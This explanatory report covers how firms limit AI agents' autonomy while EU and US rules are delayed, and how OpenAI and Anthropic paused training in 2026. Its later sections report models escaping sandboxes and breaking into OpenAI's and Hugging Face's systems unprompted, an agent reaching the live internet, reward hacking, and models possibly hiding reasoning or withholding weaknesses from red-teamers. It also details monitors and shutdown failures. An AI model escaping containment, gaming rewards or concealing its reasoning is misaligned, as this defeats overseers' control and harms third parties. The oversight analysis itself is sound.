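# Corporate self-restraint on AI autonomy while binding standards remain unwritten

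## What does it mean for a firm to limit AI autonomy before the law does?

Corporate self-restraint on AI autonomy means that companies that build or use artificial intelligence decide for themselves how much it may do without a person. Many of these decisions are mundane, such as whether a wholesaler lets an AI system pay its suppliers unattended. If connected to the wholesaler's accounts and bank, the system can match each invoice to an order, choose the payment date and send the money. No AI law in the European Union or the United States requires a clerk to approve each payment first or expressly allows the wholesaler to skip that approval. Ordinary law still governs the money, but the wholesaler alone has to decide whether the system may pay at all, up to what sum, and who reviews the payments afterwards.

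### Agents, autonomy and the firms that set it

The system in this example is an AI agent, which plans and takes actions through tools such as browsers, code or payment systems instead of only producing text. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish between handing over the choice of goal and handing over the choice of means. Here, a person sets the goal of paying suppliers on time, and the agent works out the steps. It revises them as information comes in, may recruit other AI systems to help, and starts transactions itself. Because nobody specified these steps in advance, some of them will surprise the firm.

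Autonomy means how much an AI system may do before a person must approve, check or take over. It is separate from ability, since a firm can give a very capable agent little autonomy. It also comes in degrees. The wholesaler's agent could prepare payments for a clerk to release, pay invoices under €500 and queue the rest, or pay everything and leave the clerk a monthly list. These limits can weaken in practice. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI system's suggestions may stop exercising judgment and rubber-stamp them. The clerk would then be releasing payments without really checking them.

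Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved considerably. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Models have become much stronger since, so these losses are a poor guide to what an agent would do today, but the experiment still shows that success in one office can be weak evidence of success in another.

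Two kinds of company make these choices. A developer trains AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. A deployer uses AI models or agents in its own work or products, as the wholesaler does, or as a software firm does when it builds a bookkeeping agent on somebody else's model. (Legal texts cut this differently. The EU's AI Act treats the software firm as a "provider" and only the wholesaler as a "deployer", while Reed and colleagues keep "deployer" for the firm in the middle and call the wholesaler a "user".)

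A developer decides whether to train a more capable model, whether to release it and which requests it should refuse, and those decisions affect every customer. A deployer decides, only for its own business, which accounts the agent can open, how much it can spend and whose approval it needs. In Reed and colleagues' account of the supply chain, developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them, and the reverse is true of customers. One company can be both developer and deployer, as Anthropic was when it used its own model to stock its vending machine.

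Companies have three main ways to limit AI autonomy. A voluntary pause is a firm's decision to stop an AI activity, such as a training run, for a time when no law requires it to. Autonomy tiers group a firm's AI uses by the actions permitted and the human checks required, so that an agent that reads invoices faces fewer checks than one that pays them. Purchasing rules are conditions on autonomy that a buyer or seller puts into a contract, questionnaire or certificate requirement, so that one company's limits can apply to another.

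People disagree about what this restraint achieves. Defenders claim that it spreads, because other firms copy the careful ones and lawmakers later borrow from them. Sceptics reply that it only delays adoption, and that a cautious firm ends up in the same place a year or two later. A more worrying claim is that restraint displaces the activity to firms that accept it. All three claims compare restraint with what the law would have required anyway, so assessing them requires an account of the law as of December 2026.

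### The European Union: a binding Act with its main duties postponed

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its most demanding duties concern "high-risk" systems and include human oversight, which makes them the nearest thing in EU law to a general limit on autonomy. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, a date that AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, also gives. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

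In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers justify the amendment by saying that late technical standards, and late national arrangements for supervising and certifying systems, made compliance more burdensome than expected. Standards matter because the Act states its duties in general terms and engineers need something more specific. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write a standard, the Commission compares it with the Act, and if the two match, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a firm following the standard meets the duties it covers.

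That route has been slow. A presentation from the Council of the EU records a first deadline of April 2025 and a second of August 2026. One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process. According to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it gained legal effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which overstates its scope. It concerns how a provider organises governance, documentation and control over a system's life, so a software firm could follow it fully and still not know when a person must be able to stop its agent.

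The standard on human oversight, which would help with that question, was still in development in July 2026, as were those on risk management and logging. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists all three as unfinished. The draft standard on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is planned for publication on 12 January 2027.

Even with every standard finished, the Act's high-risk duties probably would not cover the wholesaler's agent in its present use. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that an AI system is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas. The list includes education and the administration of justice, but not paying for stock. If the wholesaler has the same agent screen job applicants,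 that use falls in a listed area, and the high-risk duties will apply to it from December 2027.

This reliance on intended use is a problem for agents, which people buy because they can do many things. In draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the Commission proposed treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Under a rule in the Act that the July amendment revised, a customer that makes a general system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. The wholesaler could therefore become a provider if it put its payment agent to a new, high-risk use. The original provider must help the customer with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly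 specified that nobody should adapt the system in this way.

Gardhouse and colleagues go further and argue that the duties themselves suit agents badly. An accuracy requirement assumes that a correct answer exists, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so no single allocation is correct. They also consider the oversight provisions ill-suited to systems designed to run largely without people. The accuracy objection is hard to answer, but the oversight objection is less convincing, because a legislature may reasonably want a person always involved in certain tasks, in which case the poor fit may be intentional.

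Some parts of the Act already apply. The law firm Cobalt dates the Act's transparency duties to 2 August 2026, and new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Neither covers who approves a payment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have heavier obligations. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to comply. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code lists loss of control over a model among four risks that every such developer must examine. It calls for testing the model as part of an agent with tools, and it requires the developer to restrict or withhold a release when the risk is unacceptable. A developer in the EU therefore has less freedom over autonomy than its customers do, although Gardhouse and colleagues also stress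 how much discretion the system leaves to the industry.

### The United States: federal promises, federal bills and state law

The US has no comparable federal statute, and existing federal arrangements depend on developers' agreement. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable of their time, before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order confers no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

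Later that month six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, and reads it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Trump's AI task force set the first deadlines on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the underlying accord "nonbinding". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the signatories are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and face January dates for control standards and board reviews. These dates make the commitments easier to check, but the commitments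 are still voluntary.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described in July, aimed at uniform national rules in place of a patchwork of state ones. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws standing, as do the other two proposals.
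- The MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

On this account, only the SAFE draft addresses autonomy directly. It would let the government require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues also remark that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that the "voluntary" review already has more force in practice than its legal basis implies. The bills as described put their duties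 on developers, so they have little direct bearing on the wholesaler.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The act lets each developer choose the level of risk at which its framework calls for action. A company's own limit therefore gains legal force in California once the company writes it into its framework, which is unusual for a voluntary policy.

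### Official guidance on agents

Official bodies have begun to write about agents, but mostly in non-binding documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance is voluntary for companies, opened an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. In July 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was developing ISO/IEC 42105, a guidance document on human oversight of AI systems. None of the major standards on Portail Qualité's list is specific to agents. Singapore has moved faster. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a non-binding governance framework for agents. It advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data beforehand and to decide which of its actions a person must approve, which is close to what the wholesaler needs to know.

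### Three kinds of gap

"The rules are unwritten" can therefore mean quite different things, and they are worth keeping apart.

Sometimes no rule covers what an agent may do. For example, neither the AI Act nor the federal proposals determine whether an agent may pay a supplier's invoice without a clerk. Only a legislature, or a regulator with rule-making power, can change that. Until one does, the wholesaler's €500 threshold is its own choice, and it can raise the threshold at any time.

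In other cases a rule exists without a technical standard. The EU has enacted a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems and set the dates on which it starts, but the standard that would explain how to comply is still in draft. A firm that builds an approval step into its recruitment agent now has to guess what the standard will require. If it guesses wrong, it will have to rebuild, but it will have gained some experience with human oversight.

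The remaining gap arises where a general rule exists but its application to agents is untested. Contract law, data protection and financial regulation all apply to a company that uses an agent, but they were developed for people who could foresee and control their own actions. Reed and colleagues cite a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority which warns that regulators may be unable to identify who is responsible when an AI system makes the decision. They also mention a model law on automated contracting from the United Nations' trade law commission. Under it, a company is responsible for what its system agrees to unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and phrases like "should have realised" take years of litigation to settle. A firm that sets an internal limit here is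 interpreting existing law. It is liable if its interpretation is wrong, and it may not find out until a supplier, a customer or a regulator challenges a payment that its agent has already made.

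## Why would a firm hold back when no rule requires it?

Checking invoices is expensive, which gives a wholesaler a reason to let its AI agent pay them all unattended. If 1,000 invoices arrive in a month and a clerk spends three minutes on each, approving them all takes 50 hours. A firm that accepts this cost without a legal duty may have any of several motives, and the motive largely determines how long it keeps the limit on its agent.

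### Liability under existing law

A firm may already have to pay for its AI's mistakes. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The airline's website chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later said the airline did not allow this, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, as Schneier and Sanders (2026) recount in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* The tribunal disagreed, finding that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and had to refund the difference between the two fares (McMillan, *A Word of Caution*).

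Moffatt is a weak precedent for AI agents. It comes from a small-claims tribunal and concerns a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent can also move money. According to the law firm McMillan, the decision also leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

Later cases point the same way, however. Willison (2026), in *AI and Liability*, notes a German ruling that Google is liable for errors in its AI overviews, the summaries its search engine generates. Schneier and Sanders argue that the law should treat every AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise, they say, companies could escape liability by replacing their writers, lawyers or doctors with AI. Enterprise DNA (2026), a vendor, describes a US appeals court ruling that makes deployers responsible for what their agents do, and warns that a supplier's promise to cover losses may not extend to such cases. A vendor's summary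 is weak evidence of what a court held, but the warning about contracts is sensible either way.

Suppliers can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells AI screening tools, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The court has not settled whether Workday is liable. The law firm FKKS, which describes the case, also points to the doctrine of ratification, under which a company that knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. If the wholesaler knowingly takes a discount that its agent secured by promising a larger order without permission, it may have to honour the order.

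Liability therefore gives the wholesaler a reason to cap payments, because a cap limits the cost of any one mistake. It helps much less in deciding how high the cap should be. When the likely loss is small, as with a single air fare, a firm may reasonably decide that checking costs more than the occasional claim.

Developers face a similar risk under consumer protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices without an AI statute. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over evidence ahead of possible litigation. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic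 and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The request for marketing materials matters because a company that advertises a safeguard and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers. That risk encourages firms to keep the limits they have announced, but it may also encourage them to announce fewer or to describe them vaguely.

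### What insurers exclude and require

Many firms would expect insurance to cover some of these losses, but an agent's mistakes can fall outside an ordinary policy. Most cyber policies pay after a security event such as a break-in. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes an agent that has permission to fix weaknesses in a company's network but instead exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and the agent's initial access was legitimate. Similarly, if the wholesaler's agent pays a forged invoice using bank access that the wholesaler gave it, there may be no attack for the policy to cover.

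Insurers' responses vary by type of policy. Claims Journal found cyber insurers mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI. QBE, for instance, still covers an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some executives said the industry was discussing narrower exclusions, including one for a single model failing at many companies at once. If an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, insurers may also classify it as a "non-cyber" event, which is what worries the wholesaler.

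AI exclusions are more common in other kinds of insurance. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, finds them spreading in general liability policies and in errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Many other policies do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that this could lead to disputed claims.

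An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the firm, which ought to make the firm more careful if it knows about the exclusion. Lucas says most clients have not checked their cover. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, the entrepreneur Erin Kenneally makes the same complaint and adds that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells risk evidence to insurers, so she benefits if the problem looks large.

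Insurers could influence autonomy more directly by making limits a condition of cover. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, wants to monitor every agent a customer runs, block harmful actions in advance and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If a wholesaler had such a policy, an outside party would enforce the limits on its agents. But insurers have little claims history for setting prices, and for now there is better evidence that they exclude AI risks than that they require controls.

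### The value of waiting

Uncertainty about future law is itself a reason to hold back. Suppose an agent costs 10 to build and will be worth 18 if the coming rule is lenient or 4 if it is strict, with both equally likely. If the firm builds now, the agent is worth 11 on average, a gain of 1.

Alternatively, the firm can wait a year to see the rule, then build only if it is lenient, for a gain of 8, and otherwise spend nothing. With even odds of a lenient rule, the expected gain is 4. Discounted at 10% for the year's delay, that is worth 4 / 1.1, or about 3.6 today. Waiting is better unless being late costs the firm more than about 2.6.

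The firm could also build now but add approval steps. Suppose these raise the cost to 11 and make the agent worth 10 under a strict rule, because it already does much of what the rule requires. If the rule is lenient, the firm switches the steps off and the agent is worth 18, as before.

| Choice | Gain if the rule is lenient | Gain if the rule is strict | Average value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 8 | −6 | 1 |
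| Build now with approval steps | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 8, a year later | 0 | 3.6 |

With these numbers, the agent with approval steps becomes the best choice when the loss from a one-year delay exceeds about 0.6. A firm may therefore limit an agent's autonomy to avoid postponing the agent.

The value of waiting depends heavily on when the rule arrives. If each year of waiting costs 1.5 in today's money, waiting one year is worth about 2.1, which is still more than building the unrestricted agent immediately. Waiting two years is worth only 0.3. The EU's sixteen-month postponement of its main high-risk duties could therefore have made a sensible decision to wait expensive. Waiting for a rule also makes sense only if one is coming. The wholesaler could plausibly delay a recruitment agent until the EU's requirements are clear, but no comparable rule is coming for its payment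 agent.

Some experimental evidence suggests that managers hold back in response to prospective rules. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?* (Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised online survey of more than a thousand US managers. Those who read about proposed regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, but were less inclined to adopt AI. They planned to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff or buying software. The survey measured stated intentions and predates the current generation of agents, and reading about one proposal is different from not knowing which proposal will become law. Still, the results are consistent with a mixture of greater care and postponement.

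### Heading off a law

Firms can also try to influence whether a rule arrives at all. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model companies that restrain themselves just enough to make a law not worth fighting for. Their subject is pollution, and the model has three stages:

1. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter standard. If they do, the firms lobby against them.
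3. Firms produce and sell their goods under whatever standard results.

Organising takes effort because consumers have to learn how pollution affects them and agree on a strategy. As a simplified example, suppose a law would give them protection worth 5, and winning it would take effort worth 3. They would lobby and end up 2 ahead. But if firms voluntarily provide protection worth slightly more than 2, the law would add slightly less than 3, and lobbying would no longer be worthwhile. Consumers end up slightly better off than if they had lobbied, and firms give up less than half of what the law would have required.

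The strategy works only when lobbying is moderately expensive for consumers. If it cost them 6, they would never lobby, and firms would have no reason to offer anything. If it cost 0.5, firms would have to offer more than 4.5 to prevent lobbying and might prefer to risk a law. In the 1998 working paper, Maxwell and colleagues also find that firms can prevent a law in more circumstances when they coordinate their restraint, which they see as a reason for antitrust rules to allow such coordination.

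Maxwell and colleagues studied seventeen toxic chemicals whose releases in the US fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation limited them at the time. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation in each state, and corrected statistically for the possibility that pollution itself leads people to join. States with higher estimated membership had lower releases. But companies also had to start disclosing their releases publicly in 1987, so some may have cut them to protect their reputations.

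Under certain assumptions about how lobbying works, the model finds that both firms and consumers gain from avoiding a political fight over rules. But that fight would have produced weaker rules than society needs, and voluntary restraint can lead to an even weaker outcome.

A larger difficulty in applying the model to AI is that Maxwell and colleagues assume voluntary cuts are binding, for example because a firm builds them into its factory. But the wholesaler can raise its €500 threshold in an afternoon. If people drop a campaign for legislation in return for such a limit, the firm may remove the limit soon afterwards.

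People seem willing to accept voluntary measures in place of laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less likely to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

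The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 looks like an attempt at the same thing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed it at a state dinner and then drafted it, according to reports described in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them, so signing required fairly little new action.

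The motive is harder to establish than the cost. President Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth, so the White House posed little threat of regulation. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time, which would be odd if the only aim was to avoid a law. If the aim was to head off government action, the accord had limited success. Ruberry (2026) points out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that news of the FTC's investigation came one day later. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that incomplete participation makes such a pledge less persuasive.

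### Reputation, recruitment and fear of harm

Customers and activists can pressure a firm even when legislators do not. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models this pressure and finds that, without an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts. It also finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

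AI developers have had reason to worry about public opinion in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction, according to Claims Journal, although nobody reported damage. In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Rugaber and colleagues report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that OpenAI wanted to make confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". That explanation reflects concern about both the model and how people see it, which an outsider cannot easily separate.

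Recruitment is another motive for developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that visible caution attracts staff. Recruitment probably matters much less to a wholesaler, whose job applicants are unlikely to ask about its payment thresholds.

Real fear of harm is the hardest motive to measure. At the White House, Amodei said that the technology had "very real risks", but a company can make such statements without giving anything up. Halting a rollout is stronger evidence of fear because it delays revenue, even if it also protects the company's reputation. For the wholesaler, fear and self-interest mostly coincide because its agent might lose the wholesaler's own money. A developer whose model attacks other companies may bear only a fraction of the damage, so its managers would have to care about outsiders to be careful enough.

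### Revenue, investors and rivals

Restraint also costs money, which weighs against all these motives. A developer earns nothing from a model it withholds, and the wholesaler pays for its clerk's 50 hours every month, even in months when the clerk finds no mistakes. The benefits are harder to see because they are losses that did not happen, so a manager looking for savings will find the cost of an approval step in the accounts but not its value.

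Investors want growth, which favours fast releases, but they also dislike legal trouble, which favours restraint. Anthropic was pitching its first public share offering on the day the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. The company warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. For a company in that position, some restraint protects the share price. It is less clear that investors would reward restraint against harms that nobody is likely to sue over.

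Rivals add to the pressure, because a customer who dislikes one firm's limits may go elsewhere. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told the Associated Press that "race dynamics" were driving unsafe decisions by developers while the public bore the consequences. He concluded that only liability, regulation and a change in those dynamics would reduce the harm. That seems too strong for the wholesaler, which has good reasons of its own to avoid paying forged invoices. It is more convincing for frontier developers, whose mistakes can seriously harm people they have no contract with.

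### Which motives survive a binding rule

Restraint that comes from waiting for a rule should end soonest. Once the rule is known, the uncertainty that justified the approval steps is gone, and the firm will remove them if the rule is lenient. Restraint meant to head off a law also loses its purpose when the law passes, unless a stricter one might follow. Maxwell and colleagues do find a lasting effect in their model. If a law passes despite voluntary cuts, it requires smaller further cuts than it would have without them, but the difference is less than the voluntary cuts, so the total is higher. This result again depends on firms being unable to reverse their cuts.

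Liability should remain a motive for longer, because an AI statute would not normally abolish negligence or contract law. But the statute might weaken the incentive to do more than the minimum if courts came to accept compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Insurance could become a stronger motive, since an official standard would give insurers something to check before they offer cover. How long reputation matters depends on how long the public stays interested. Fear of harm can outlast any rule, but only while the people who feel it are in charge and the firm can afford to act on it.

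Several motives can produce the same €500 threshold, so the threshold alone is weak evidence of how long it will last. Asking the wholesaler what would persuade it to raise the limit is more informative. If it would do so once a rule is published, it is probably just waiting for the rule. If it first wants a year of payments without a serious error, it is managing a risk that will still exist after the rule arrives.

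## How do AI developers' voluntary pauses work, and what ends them?

The conditions for lifting a limit matter even more when a firm has stopped an activity altogether. Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays a forged invoice and the wholesaler stops it from making any payments. The forged invoice is the trigger of this voluntary pause. The scope is whatever stops, but a careful description also covers what continues, since the agent may still prepare payments for a clerk to release. The exit condition is what must be true before the paused activity may resume. For example, the wholesaler might require the agent to spot fifty forged invoices in a row. Somebody has to check that the agent has met this condition, and an outside accountant would be more convincing than the manager who bought the agent. The cost of the pause is the clerk's extra hours and perhaps some late fees.

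The same five parts (trigger, scope, exit condition, checker and cost) help describe the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026. Most of these pauses concerned training, which bears on what an AI may do without a person because developers train agents largely by letting them act.

In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, a model learns from an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and earns a reward when a scoring program marks the attempt successful. Each task comes with an "environment" of files, tools and scoring rules. The model may run code or search for information thousands of times, and nobody watches most of the attempts. It can also learn to collect the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers therefore try to keep this activity inside a sandbox, an isolated computer system,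 and they do the same when they test a model's ability to break into computers.

### OpenAI's four stops in the summer

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards when the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). No one had directed them to. An OpenAI team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not see their significance. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

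The company then stopped several things at different times, as it explains in that post and in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

- Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restarted this work piece by piece.
- It paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
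- It held back its largest planned RL run without giving an end date.
- On 7 August, it paused internal work on a coming model, Astra, wherever that work fell short of stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the reason: the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

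The two-week figure in the headlines therefore applies to only one of the four stops. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* fairly called the pause "narrower than the word implies". Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also prioritized safety research when it moved work into the more secure environments.

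Some of OpenAI's conditions for ending the pause were easier to check than others. It spent the two weeks strengthening its research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses, and extending its monitoring, all of which an engineer can check. For the largest run, it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended, but it published no test for how much evidence was enough, so its managers could decide that themselves. The company promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve a restart, but it didn't name the people or teams.

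Astra's release was still on hold on 26 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control* reports that OpenAI later introduced the model as GPT-6 Astra. That ended the wait for Astra, which is separate from the hold on the largest run.

OpenAI also set up a rule for much smaller pauses. Automatic detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. In the most serious cases, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, which is appropriate if a model can do serious damage within hours.

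The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches. If that activity would keep OpenAI's chips busy for ten weeks, adding the monitoring would keep the same chips busy for about twelve. Reinforcement learning also involves computing that this figure leaves out, so the delay to a whole run would be proportionally smaller. Every monitored run needs this extra computing, whereas the two-week pause was a one-time delay. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

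### Why OpenAI stopped again in September

On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the public internet, although OpenAI had meant it to work from a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This pause was broader than the two-week one. As OpenAI worded it, the pause still allowed work on less capable models and tool-free use of the most capable ones.

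The incident came about a month after OpenAI described its new safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI had met its own conditions for restarting RL, but those conditions were too weak.

Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That is five times as long as the August rule allowed staff to rule out a false alarm in the most serious cases, so either OpenAI ranked this alert as less serious or the rule did not work.

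This time, OpenAI said when it announced the pause that it would resume training after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). On 23 October it announced that training had resumed, after it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted at most about five weeks, counting from the incident to the announcement, and some runs may have restarted earlier.

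Cutting off a model's internet access protects better than monitoring how the model uses it, because nobody has to react in time. But OpenAI had believed that the September agent was offline too, so the protection depends heavily on how well the company tested the new barriers. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI describes attacking them with its strongest models, which can try far more routes than human testers can. But this meant relying on models to find weaknesses that similar models might later exploit, and a model that missed or withheld one would make the barriers look safer than they were.

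During the pause, OpenAI also proposed a more general exit condition. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The September stop shows how this could work. OpenAI's argument for running the agent had assumed it could not reach the live internet, and once that assumption failed, the argument no longer supported the run. However, OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and under its proposal the developer would still write the argument.

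### Anthropic's spring freeze and summer pauses

In February, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking in a model called Mythos Preview and undid three days of training. By spring it was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

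In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It does not describe halting training, so the freeze was narrower than either of OpenAI's RL pauses. Staff used the month to rebuild the system, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The reviewers were Anthropic's own employees, and the company later found that some had dismissed correct automated warnings.

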